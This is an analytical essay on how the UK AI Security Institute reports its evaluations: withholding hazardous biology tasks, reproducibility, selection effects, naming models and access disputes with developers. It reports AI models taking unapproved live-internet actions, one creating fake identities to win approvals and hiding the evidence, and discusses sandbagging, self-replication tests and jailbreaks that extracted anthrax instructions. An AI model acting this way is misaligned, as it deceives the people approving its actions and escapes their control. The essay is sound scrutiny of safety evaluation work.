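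US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could only advise, because it had no legal power over publication. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, its main concern was whether the knowledge could help someone create a virus capable of causing a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. The board decided that the benefits for treatments, vaccines and monitoring wild birds did not justify the security risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

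*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals remove key details. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still be able to get them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The journals agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the US government produce a written plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

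The plan for partial secrecy soon collapsed. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. The board then looked at revised versions of the papers, concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed, and reversed its advice. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that it also did so because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published its paper in May.

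The board had also become involved only after Fouchier presented his work at a conference in September 2011. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release information draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. AISI is less likely to have this problem, because it designs its own tests and can decide what to withhold before outsiders have seen anything. It also has working channels to AI companies and government partners. But the Trends Report mentions no way for independent researchers to see the withheld details, so AISI has not solved the problem Berns described for those researchers.

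Redaction also affects AISI's readers differently, because they mainly lose the chance to check the finding. That finding is how well models perform, and a minister or a hospital can use it without seeing the tasks. The mutations, by contrast, were themselves the scientific finding, and health officials wanted to know them so they could look for them in wild birds.

### Software flaws

Security researchers handle dangerous details differently. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, keeps the flaw secret while users are defenceless and sets a date for the secrecy to end. The deadline also puts pressure on makers who might otherwise ignore the problem.

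Jailbreaks of closed models fit this precedent fairly well. AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, and a developer can change the safeguards on its own servers for every user at once. Publishing the technique after the fix would help other companies check their own models. But a fix may block one version of an attack without blocking the idea behind it, and a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. The 10-minute jailbreak shows that not every developer will necessarily fix a weakness once it is published.

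The precedent does not work for open-weight models, because people run their own copies of the weights and the developer cannot patch a weakness in them. It also does not work for dangerous biological knowledge. A company can improve a model's safeguards, but a marking scheme that lists the essential parts of a procedure would stay useful to anyone who had it, with or without AI. The bird flu papers are therefore the closer comparison for AISI's biology tasks.

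AISI could better explain what it withholds about safeguards by using coordinated disclosure. In December 2025, it did not say whether the developers had fixed the two jailbreaks in its comparison, or when it might publish the new one. Unless AISI sets a date or condition for publication, details that should be withheld only for a time can easily stay secret indefinitely.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

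AISI can publish a withheld task later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back a published one. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns against even citing hazards that are already public. Each citation seems almost harmless, but together they gather dangerous technical details where anyone can find them. The article omits some of its own references for this reason.

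The risk of publishing a dangerous fact also depends on the type of attacker. A sophisticated group may already know the fact or be able to rediscover it, so publishing it changes little. Lewis and colleagues point out that publication can still help the large number of unskilled attackers, many of whom could never find even an easy fact by themselves. AISI worries about these attackers, so "they could find it anyway" is a poor argument for publishing its biology tasks. But this reason for secrecy gets weaker as models improve, because withholding information from a report protects very little if a novice can get it from a widely available model.

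Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that openness, at least in peacetime, would make a country stronger even in purely military terms. He also argued that people who work with secrets gain status and power from them, so it is not surprising that they see publication as a danger. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Nothing suggests that AISI has withheld details to protect itself, but it decides what is too dangerous to publish and benefits when nobody can find its mistakes.

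Secrecy can also keep a false alarm from being discovered. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. Lewis and colleagues explain that this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. If AISI made a similar mistake in a hazardous test, for example by accepting instructions that would not work, outsiders would find it very hard to notice.

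This is a strong argument for letting other experts examine dangerous findings, but not for publishing them to everyone. The laboratories that corrected the error had received the bacterium from other scientists and did not need the sequence to be public. There are strong reasons for secrecy about marking schemes, transcripts and working jailbreaks in biology, but they don't justify hiding which broad groups of tasks AISI counts as high-risk, or whether it is withholding a detail because of misuse, contamination, a company's wishes or national security.

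## How far outsiders can check an aggregated report

Anyone who doubts a number in the Trends Report could try to repeat the test, examine the raw results, or at least read how AISI got them. How much they can check varies greatly by claim. Some claims are supported by a published paper, but one of the most alarming is supported by only two sentences.

### What AISI has made public

The claims about politics are among the easiest to check. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its study of how chatbots change people's political views in *Science* on 4 December 2025, two weeks before the Trends Report, according to its list of posts. AISI compared people's views before and after a conversation with a model. To isolate the effect of a model's size, it trained a range of open models for conversation in the same way, and other researchers could repeat this. The results for closed models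 are harder to check because companies keep their training methods secret and AISI had to use outside estimates of the computing power involved.

Readers can sometimes test claims even in a short summary. The AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and reported that 32 per cent of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which it equated to 13 per cent of eligible voters. The two figures are consistent only if about 41 per cent of voters used chatbots at all, which a reader could compare with other surveys. In a related experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves. AISI acknowledged that other studies had found otherwise, and readers can compare its result with theirs.

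AISI also co-wrote a paper with Gray Swan AI, an AI security testing company, using attacks from a public competition. The R² between models' general ability and their resistance to attack was 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. This supports AISI's claim that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI cited no paper for its better-known comparison of two models, one of which took 40 times as long to break as the other.

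Much of AISI's testing software is public too. AISI released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in April 2024, and Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, that November. Outsiders can use them to test a model much as AISI would, but they can't reproduce individual points on AISI's cyber or biology charts without the private tasks and the models' names.

AISI has explained how it writes and marks its chemistry and biology questions, but it keeps the questions private. Readers can judge the method and compare the results with those of other people's tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models also beat experts on other researchers' benchmarks. This makes AISI's broad claim more believable, but it does not confirm that the best models are 60 per cent better than experts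 rather than 30.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) findings on sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose, are harder to confirm. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. Outsiders can study how reliable such monitors are, because AISI has published research on them, but they cannot search the transcripts. AISI warned that models might be underperforming in ways the monitor misses.

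The table shows what readers of the December 2025 report had to go on for six of its claims.

| Claim | What is public | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models are more persuasive | A paper in *Science*; open models that anyone can train | The training of closed models |
| Models are better at self-replication tasks | A paper describing 20 tests | Why the trend uses only 11 of them |
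| Models beat experts in chemistry and biology | The method, the rough number of questions, the experts' scores | The questions, the answers and the models' names |
| Models can do harder cyber tasks | The framework and the difficulty levels | The tasks and the models' names |
| AI helps novices write instructions for recovering a virus | The size of the effect and its confidence interval | The number of people, the models and the marking |
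| Novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI | The claim itself | Almost everything |

### Eleven tasks out of twenty

Even a claim backed by a public paper can mislead if readers see only some of the results. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises when published results differ systematically from unpublished ones. It can happen without dishonesty. For example, an evaluator might drop a test because it broke, because it cost too much to run, or because every model failed it.

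RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) benchmark for self-replication, has 20 evaluations, and the trend in the December report uses 11 of them. On these 11, AISI found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and that two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. With so few tasks, the standard error of a 60 per cent score could be as large as 15 percentage points, but the rise is much larger than that, so models clearly got better at these tasks. AISI did not explain why it left out the other nine evaluations, and including them could change the trend considerably.

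Suppose, as an invented example, that a model averages 60 per cent on the 11 published tasks and 10 per cent on the other nine. Its average over all 20 would be:

(11 × 60 + 9 × 10) / 20 = 37.5

If a report's average of 60 per cent covers only 11 of 20 tasks, and the model passed the other nine 10 per cent of the time, its average over all 20 would be about 38 per cent. If it passed those nine 90 per cent of the time, the average would be about 74 per cent. Omitting tasks can also change the trend. If scores on the nine had stayed at 10 per cent since 2023, the average over all 20 would have risen from about 7 to 38 per cent, while the reported average rose from 5 to 60.

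An average can also hide the stage at which models fail. AISI showed in a separate chart that the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and stay there. In another invented example, a model succeeds 90, 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time at four stages of self-replication. Its average is 60 per cent, but it completes all four stages about 7 per cent of the time if they are independent.

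The AI Security Institute wrote in its summary of the report that abilities relevant to self-replication were improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer left out this condition in the subheading of *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which said that models were getting better at self-replication.

AISI also showed results for only the first three of the nine stages in its simulated cyberattack. Success rates were already low on the second and third stages, but readers can't conclude that models did even worse on later ones, because AISI tested each stage in isolation and a later stage isn't necessarily harder. Readers also can't work out from three separate stages how often a model would have completed the whole attack.

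AISI handled this better in July 2026, when it compared open and closed models. It used 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks and explained that this allowed comparisons with earlier results. It also plotted each model's progress through all 32 steps of a simulated attack, with the range between the best and worst runs. Readers can see that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, a difference that a chart of only the first three steps would have hidden.

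### Novices in the laboratory

The claim that most needs checking is the AI Security Institute's (AISI) statement that novices in its own unpublished research "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with the help of a large language model. Novices here are people with little or no laboratory training, and wet lab tasks involve handling chemicals or biological material. AISI added that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It did not report how many people took part, what they had to do, which models they used, how many succeeded, or whether a comparison group worked without AI. It wrote only that it aimed to release more of these results.

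Readers can learn much more about AISI's study of written instructions for recovering a virus than about the laboratory claim, which gives no number to work from. For the study, AISI gave a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 for the 4.7-fold increase in the odds. If this is the usual 95 per cent interval and each person wrote one set of instructions, a statistician can work out that the study had at least about 260 participants.

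The headline in Transformer went further than AISI had. AISI called the laboratory tasks hard, not dangerous. Saying that AI made them "accessible" also implies that novices could not have done them without it. AISI may have evidence for this, but it did not publish any.

Hong and colleagues ran a large public trial of a similar question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals and a list of materials, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

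The main measure was whether a person completed three tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI may still have helped. With only nine successes, the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or made it 2.6 times as high. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

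There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

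AISI's claim and Hong and colleagues' main result may both be true, although they seem to conflict. AISI wrote that novices "can succeed" with AI, and in the trial more than two-thirds of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, but so did more than half of those without it. If AISI's studies had no comparison group, its novices might have done almost as well with a search engine.

The studies may also have differed in difficulty, since succeeding at one hard task is much easier than completing three. AISI may have used newer models or given its participants more training in using them. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

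AISI's observation that heavier users did better is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who are making progress have more to ask about, and keen participants may both work harder and ask more questions. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link among people growing cells and found no clear relationship, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out the link AISI reported (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

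In the trial, AI appears to have improved novices' laboratory work less than it improved their written instructions in the December report. If AI had also raised the odds of completing the three tasks 4.7-fold, about 25 per cent of the AI group would have succeeded. Only 5.2 per cent did, and even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 17 per cent. At least with the models of mid-2025, writing feasible instructions was evidently much easier than carrying them out.

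That may already have changed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial might turn out differently. Outsiders could work this out because they had the transcripts from the trial, but they have nothing comparable from AISI's laboratory studies.

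AISI would not help an attacker by publishing the number of participants in its laboratory studies, the success rates or whether there was a comparison group. It has supported a more open study in another sensitive field by commissioning RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cyber security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND published these details, but AISI did not give the number of participants, the dates or the kind of tasks for its laboratory studies.

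### How far open models trail closed ones

Readers can check more of the AI Security Institute's estimates of the gap between open and closed models, though they may find it hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. In December 2025, the institute put the gap at four to eight months. The lower figure came from an index that the company Artificial Analysis builds from several benchmarks, and the higher one from METR's time horizons. The institute measured how long it took for an open model to match each leading closed model, and an outsider with the same data could repeat the calculation.

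Anyone recalculating how far open models lag behind closed ones would have to decide how to count closed models that no open model had yet matched. Suppose open models matched three closed models after four, five and six months, while a fourth closed model came out ten months ago and is still ahead. The average lag for the first three is five months, but including the fourth raises it to at least 6.25. Leaving out the unmatched model therefore makes open models look closer than they are. AISI marked such models on its chart but did not explain how it accounted for them in its estimate.

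The newer estimate, published in July 2026, comes from AISI's own cyber tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The two ends of "four to seven months" therefore come from different kinds of test and are not a margin of error. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it considers the evidence for the longer gap weaker.

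Because AISI named the models, other researchers can test them on their own cyber tasks. Checking whether the gap has narrowed is much harder, because the earlier figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests that AISI has not published. The Trends Report's figure of four to eight months can't be used instead because it measures general ability. Comparing it with the new figure would show almost no change, whereas AISI's two cyber estimates suggest that the gap has shrunk by about a third.

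AISI also changed its label from "open-source" models in December to "open-weight" models in July. Open-weight models need only have public parameters, whereas open-source models, by AISI's own definition, also come with their code and training data. It is unclear whether AISI applied that stricter definition in December.

AISI warned in July that its results did not cover other capabilities. They also did not predict whether open models would match the jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had not matched those two models, so they did not affect the estimated gap of four to seven months. If open models take a year to match them, the gap will have been wider than estimated.

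### Publishing part of a test

AISI could let readers judge its tests by publishing a few sample tasks, but models could then learn the answers, which would inflate scores more on small sets than on large ones. If AISI published five of its 280 or so biology questions, a model that scored 40 per cent would gain only about one percentage point by learning the answers. But AISI has just eight expert-level cyber tasks in the set it uses for long-term comparisons, so a single published task would account for an eighth of the score.

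Sample tasks can also mislead, because an evaluator will be tempted to show its best ones. AISI could avoid this by choosing the samples at random. For biology, it could first exclude the dangerous questions and state how many it excluded, so that readers know how much of the test the samples represent.

AISI could also publish whole tests once it no longer needs them. The easier cyber tasks are good candidates, because the best models now solve nearly all of them. However, AISI still uses old tasks to compare new models with earlier ones, and it would have to end that trend line once the answers were public. Readers would also get the tasks long after ministers and companies had acted on the results. Waiting may not make dangerous biology tasks any safer to publish.

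### Letting other experts look

AISI could let vetted researchers read hazardous tasks, marking schemes and transcripts in a secure room without taking copies. The researchers might catch mistakes that don't show up in an average score. This would take AISI's time and increase the number of people who know the details.

Suitable people may also be hard to find, because those who know the subject best often already work with AISI. SecureBio, which helped reanalyse the laboratory trial, also worked with AISI to test whether AI can rebuild specialist biological tools (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). That makes it well qualified to check AISI's biology results, but less independent.

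Outside reviewers could instead examine the evidence and publish only a statement about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, similarly recommends that a company leave sensitive details out of its report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement. AISI could review a company's evidence this way, but its own evidence would have to be reviewed by another country's institute or a panel of outside scientists.

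An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial and approved publication. Two board members represented funders of the research, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. Hong and colleagues disclosed this, so readers can take it into account. A review of AISI's work should be equally open about its reviewers, and about what they saw and where they disagreed, since readers would have to rely on their judgement.

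A second institute could go further and run its own tests. AISI already works with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, was well behind the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Because this benchmark came from outside AISI, a fault in AISI's own tasks could not have affected that test.

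But two institutes that work together can make the same mistakes. For a real replication, CAISI would have to test the models on its own tasks before seeing AISI's scores. That would take staff time and computing power that both institutes could use to test new models. If their results differed, they would probably have to share private tasks to find out why.

### Deciding in advance what to report

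An easier remedy for selection effects is for AISI to announce in advance which models and tasks each edition will cover, and explain any omissions. For self-replication, explaining the nine missing tasks might have taken one sentence.

A rule about which models to test would be harder to follow, because AISI depends on developers for early access. In September 2026, AISI wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI therefore can't promise to test every leading model, but it could list the ones it couldn't test.

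Plans also sometimes have to change, for example when a task turns out to be faulty. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the participants started work and recorded the later changes. They lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. This would normally look suspicious, but readers can judge it for themselves because the researchers reported what they changed and when.

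AISI could also follow a reporting standard such as STREAM, which sets out the facts readers need in 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. The Trends Report meets quite a few of these for its biology questions. It gives the approximate number of questions, describes the experts, and reports their average score and how many times AISI repeated each task. It does not include a sample question and answer, identify the model versions, or explain what score would suggest a dangerous ability. Of these, only identifying the model versions would conflict with AISI's decision to leave out names, and AISI could show the versions to a reviewer.

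Outsiders can apply such a checklist without the evaluator's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three developers' reports that predate the standard. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess the reporting and not the test, so an evaluator could meet every criterion with badly written questions.

The current version of STREAM covers sets of test questions and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. But AISI could improve its laboratory claim without a full standard. It could start by stating how many novices took part, how many succeeded, and how many would have succeeded without AI, judging by a comparison group. If there was no comparison group, it should say so.

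## Naming models while depending on developers for access

AISI could name the models in most of its charts without describing any of its tests. The reasons for withholding tests mainly concern attackers and contamination, while the reasons for withholding names mainly concern companies. Withholding names also has a different effect on readers, who lose the chance to hold a developer to account.

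### What a name reveals

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute says it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it links the omission of model names to the report's focus on broad trends. It does not claim that naming the models would help an attacker.

Model names on a capability chart would help a criminal very little, since developers already advertise how good their models are at coding and science. The names are also easier to guess than they seem, because AISI plots each model at its public release date and only a few companies release frontier models in any one quarter.

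Deciding whether to name a model is harder when the finding concerns its safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name "for safety reasons". That was sensible while the weakness remained unfixed, because the name would have saved an attacker with similar software most of the work of trying each leading model in turn. But this reason no longer applies once the developer fixes the weakness. The reporters did name OpenAI's newest chatbot, which the same team had coaxed into giving hacking tips in about six hours.

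AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It wrote that the difference usually came from how much effort a company had put into its defences and which of its systems it chose to protect best. This makes the missing names more awkward, because AISI attributed weak safeguards to decisions by particular companies but did not name them. In the same chapter, it named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of firms that had added new layers of defence.

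Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) advised banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations to stop relying on trusted suppliers and to assess AI systems as they would any other high-risk infrastructure. AISI had already done much of that work, but because it withheld the models' names, each customer has to pay to repeat it to find out which products are weak.

### The case for leaving names out

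AISI says it leaves out model names because the report is about trends. That reason works for the capability charts, since a line through the best scores needs dates but not names. It is less convincing for safeguards, where one chart compares two recent models from different providers. That chart compares developers, but it leaves out the names that would make the comparison useful to a customer.

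Access is a better reason to leave out names. Companies voluntarily let AISI test unreleased models, and AISI also needs their help afterwards. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the models, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. According to the government's factsheet, AISI's findings feed into its "day‑to‑day engagement" with companies. AISI also advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. A company that expected a bad headline might submit fewer models, or submit them too late for AISI to do much. The public would then get neither the names nor the fixes. AISI has not said that it leaves out names to protect these relationships, but the inference is plausible.

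Developers also have a fair complaint about named results. AISI sometimes tests a version of a model whose safeguards differ from those of the public product, so a score published under the model's name might not apply to the product people can buy. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected that AISI and its American counterpart lack common testing standards. AISI could address much of the developers' complaint by stating which version it tested and publishing the developer's reply.

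The access argument also applies mainly before a model is released. Once the model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer would and publish the result under the model's name. AISI still needs the developer's cooperation for some work, such as testing the model with its safeguards switched off, but not for an ordinary capability score.

### From colours to names

AISI's practice on naming models has changed several times. In May 2024, AISI (2024) published results for five unnamed language models that were already in public use. According to Longterm Wiki's online reference page *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, which limited accountability but still allowed comparison. For example, a reader could follow Green across tests to see whether a model that was good at chemistry was also easy to jailbreak.

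The two joint reports with the US institute in late 2024 named the models they tested. In Raconteur's summary, OpenAI's o1 performed about as well overall as the company's GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biology and engineering, but its safeguards were less robust and AISI found several ways around them.

Anthropic kept submitting models after that unflattering result. It first left AISI out of pre-release testing in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This is only one company, and it may have seen the result before publication, but its case is evidence against the fear that developers will end access if an evaluator names a model's weakness.

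In December 2025 AISI went back to leaving models unnamed and also stopped labelling them by colour. Readers of the Trends Report can't tell whether the model whose safeguards a public jailbreak defeated in 10 minutes was also among the best at biology. That combination would matter more than either result alone, and colour labels would have revealed it without naming the model.

Four months later AISI was naming models again. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It called the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

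The main evidence was AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that the model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, a little over halfway. A partial attack might still be useful to an attacker, depending on what the first 18 steps give access to.

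OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart from May in which the best attempts by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber reached the final stage, full control of the network. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version OpenAI offered only to security professionals. A best attempt is weaker evidence than a success rate, because it shows that a model can finish the attack but not how often.

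AISI has not explained why it started naming models again. A report on a single model makes little sense without the name, and both developers had already announced their models. AISI could still leave names out of a second Trends Report.

### What naming gave defenders and developers

Few defenders could try Mythos Preview themselves, so AISI's results were one of their few independent sources. In the same week, ministers sent their open letter urging company boards to take responsibility for cyber security. The law firm Stephenson Harwood used the results to advise businesses. Its *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could compare Mythos with earlier systems like for like because it had run the same tests since 2023.

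Ministers could have written much the same letter about an unnamed model. The name was more useful afterwards, when it let defenders connect the score to a product whose release plans they could follow and see when a rival model reached the same level.

Naming a model also lets outside researchers check the developer's claims about it, which they could not do if it were described only as "a leading model". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, brings together the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It responds to sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. This does not show that the tests were wrong, since safeguards, better defences or luck could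 also explain the absence of a catastrophe.

AISI's results also helped developers by giving Anthropic independent support for a claim that critics had called hype and letting OpenAI show that it had caught up. Capability scores for named models can therefore work as advertising, while safeguard failures in named models embarrass the company. If AISI named models only when reporting capabilities, developers would get the publicity without the criticism.

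In August 2026 AISI published test results that were unflattering to AI companies. According to *Entity*, a page on a privately run wiki, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs a model took unapproved actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The wiki is a weak source for exact numbers, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports similar findings in general terms. In one test, a Mythos model created fake identities to get people to approve its actions and then tried to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

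An anonymous, aggregated version would have reported unapproved actions in 8 per cent of runs, and readers might have concluded that leading models in general misbehave at about that rate. Because the models are named, readers can see that almost all the actions came from one model and that five models took none.

That does not show that the other five models never take unapproved actions. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and a model with no unapproved actions in 17 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent. Naming the models shows where the problem appeared in this test and gives Anthropic a reason to explain it, but ranking the other models would require many more runs.

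### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to AISI. In its announcement, the company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. ITPro reported that British officials told the Financial Times the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

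In a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, so it had not singled out AISI. He also told Byrne that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That week, at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, Andy Burnham argued that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

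A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier ...". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early testing of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in the previous months. The two accounts could both be true if US authorities had tested those models first and then let the companies share them. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

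On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Politico's report of the White House request had not mentioned Google, which makes Gemini. Narayan did not name the other models, so his statement did not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. He also warned that anyone who relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

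The evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for the August results is weak, although those results had come out only weeks earlier. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone outside the United States, and OpenAI, whose model AISI had also named in August, still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra. If the White House was the main obstacle, AISI could not have protected its access by leaving model names out of its reports, because Washington's stated concern was who tests American models first.

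### How a missing model bends the trend

When AISI can't test the best model, its best-so-far line stays flat until it tests another model that beats the old record. Readers may take the flat stretch for a slowdown in AI progress.

The expert-level cyber scores from spring 2026 show how much losing access to a model can matter. Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4, while the best of the other two models in that comparison scored 52.4. If AISI had lost access only to Mythos Preview, a line tracking the best score would have stayed at 52.4 per cent for a few weeks, then reached the same final level when GPT-5.5 arrived. Without either model, the line would have stayed 19 points too low.

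A gap in access to one company's models therefore does little harm as long as its rivals' models are nearly as capable. A government request to several companies at once is more serious because it can cut off access to the rivals' models too. AISI would then depend more on open-weight models, which are months behind the best closed ones.

The missing models also tend to be the most capable ones. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do, and the US government has concentrated its controls on the newest models. Most models do not set records, so if models went missing at random, many gaps would not affect the line. When the strongest models are the most likely to be missing, the line is too low far more often.

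The effect on a doubling time depends on whether the delay is growing. If AISI always tests the best model three months late, every point moves three months to the right and the slope stays the same. If it starts with no delay and falls L months behind over a period of P months, it sees only P − L months of progress in that period. With a true doubling time of T, it will measure:

apparent doubling time = T × P / (P − L)

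The table takes AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months as the true doubling time. It starts from a time horizon of one hour and uses a period of one year.

| Delay after one year | Best horizon AISI has measured | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 hours | 4.7 months |
| 2 months | 4.4 hours | 5.6 months |
| 4 months | 3.3 hours | 7.1 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 hours | 9.4 months |

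A delay in access that grows to six months over a year would make progress look half as fast as it is. The error reverses when access returns. If AISI fell four months behind in one year and caught up in the next, the second year's data would contain 16 months of progress, and the doubling time would appear to be 3.5 months. Readers would see a slowdown and then a sharp acceleration, although only AISI's access had changed.

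A trend that is missing a record-setting model can also hide a real acceleration. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both of AISI's trends, as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without those two models, AISI would have had much less reason to doubt its estimate of 4.7 months.

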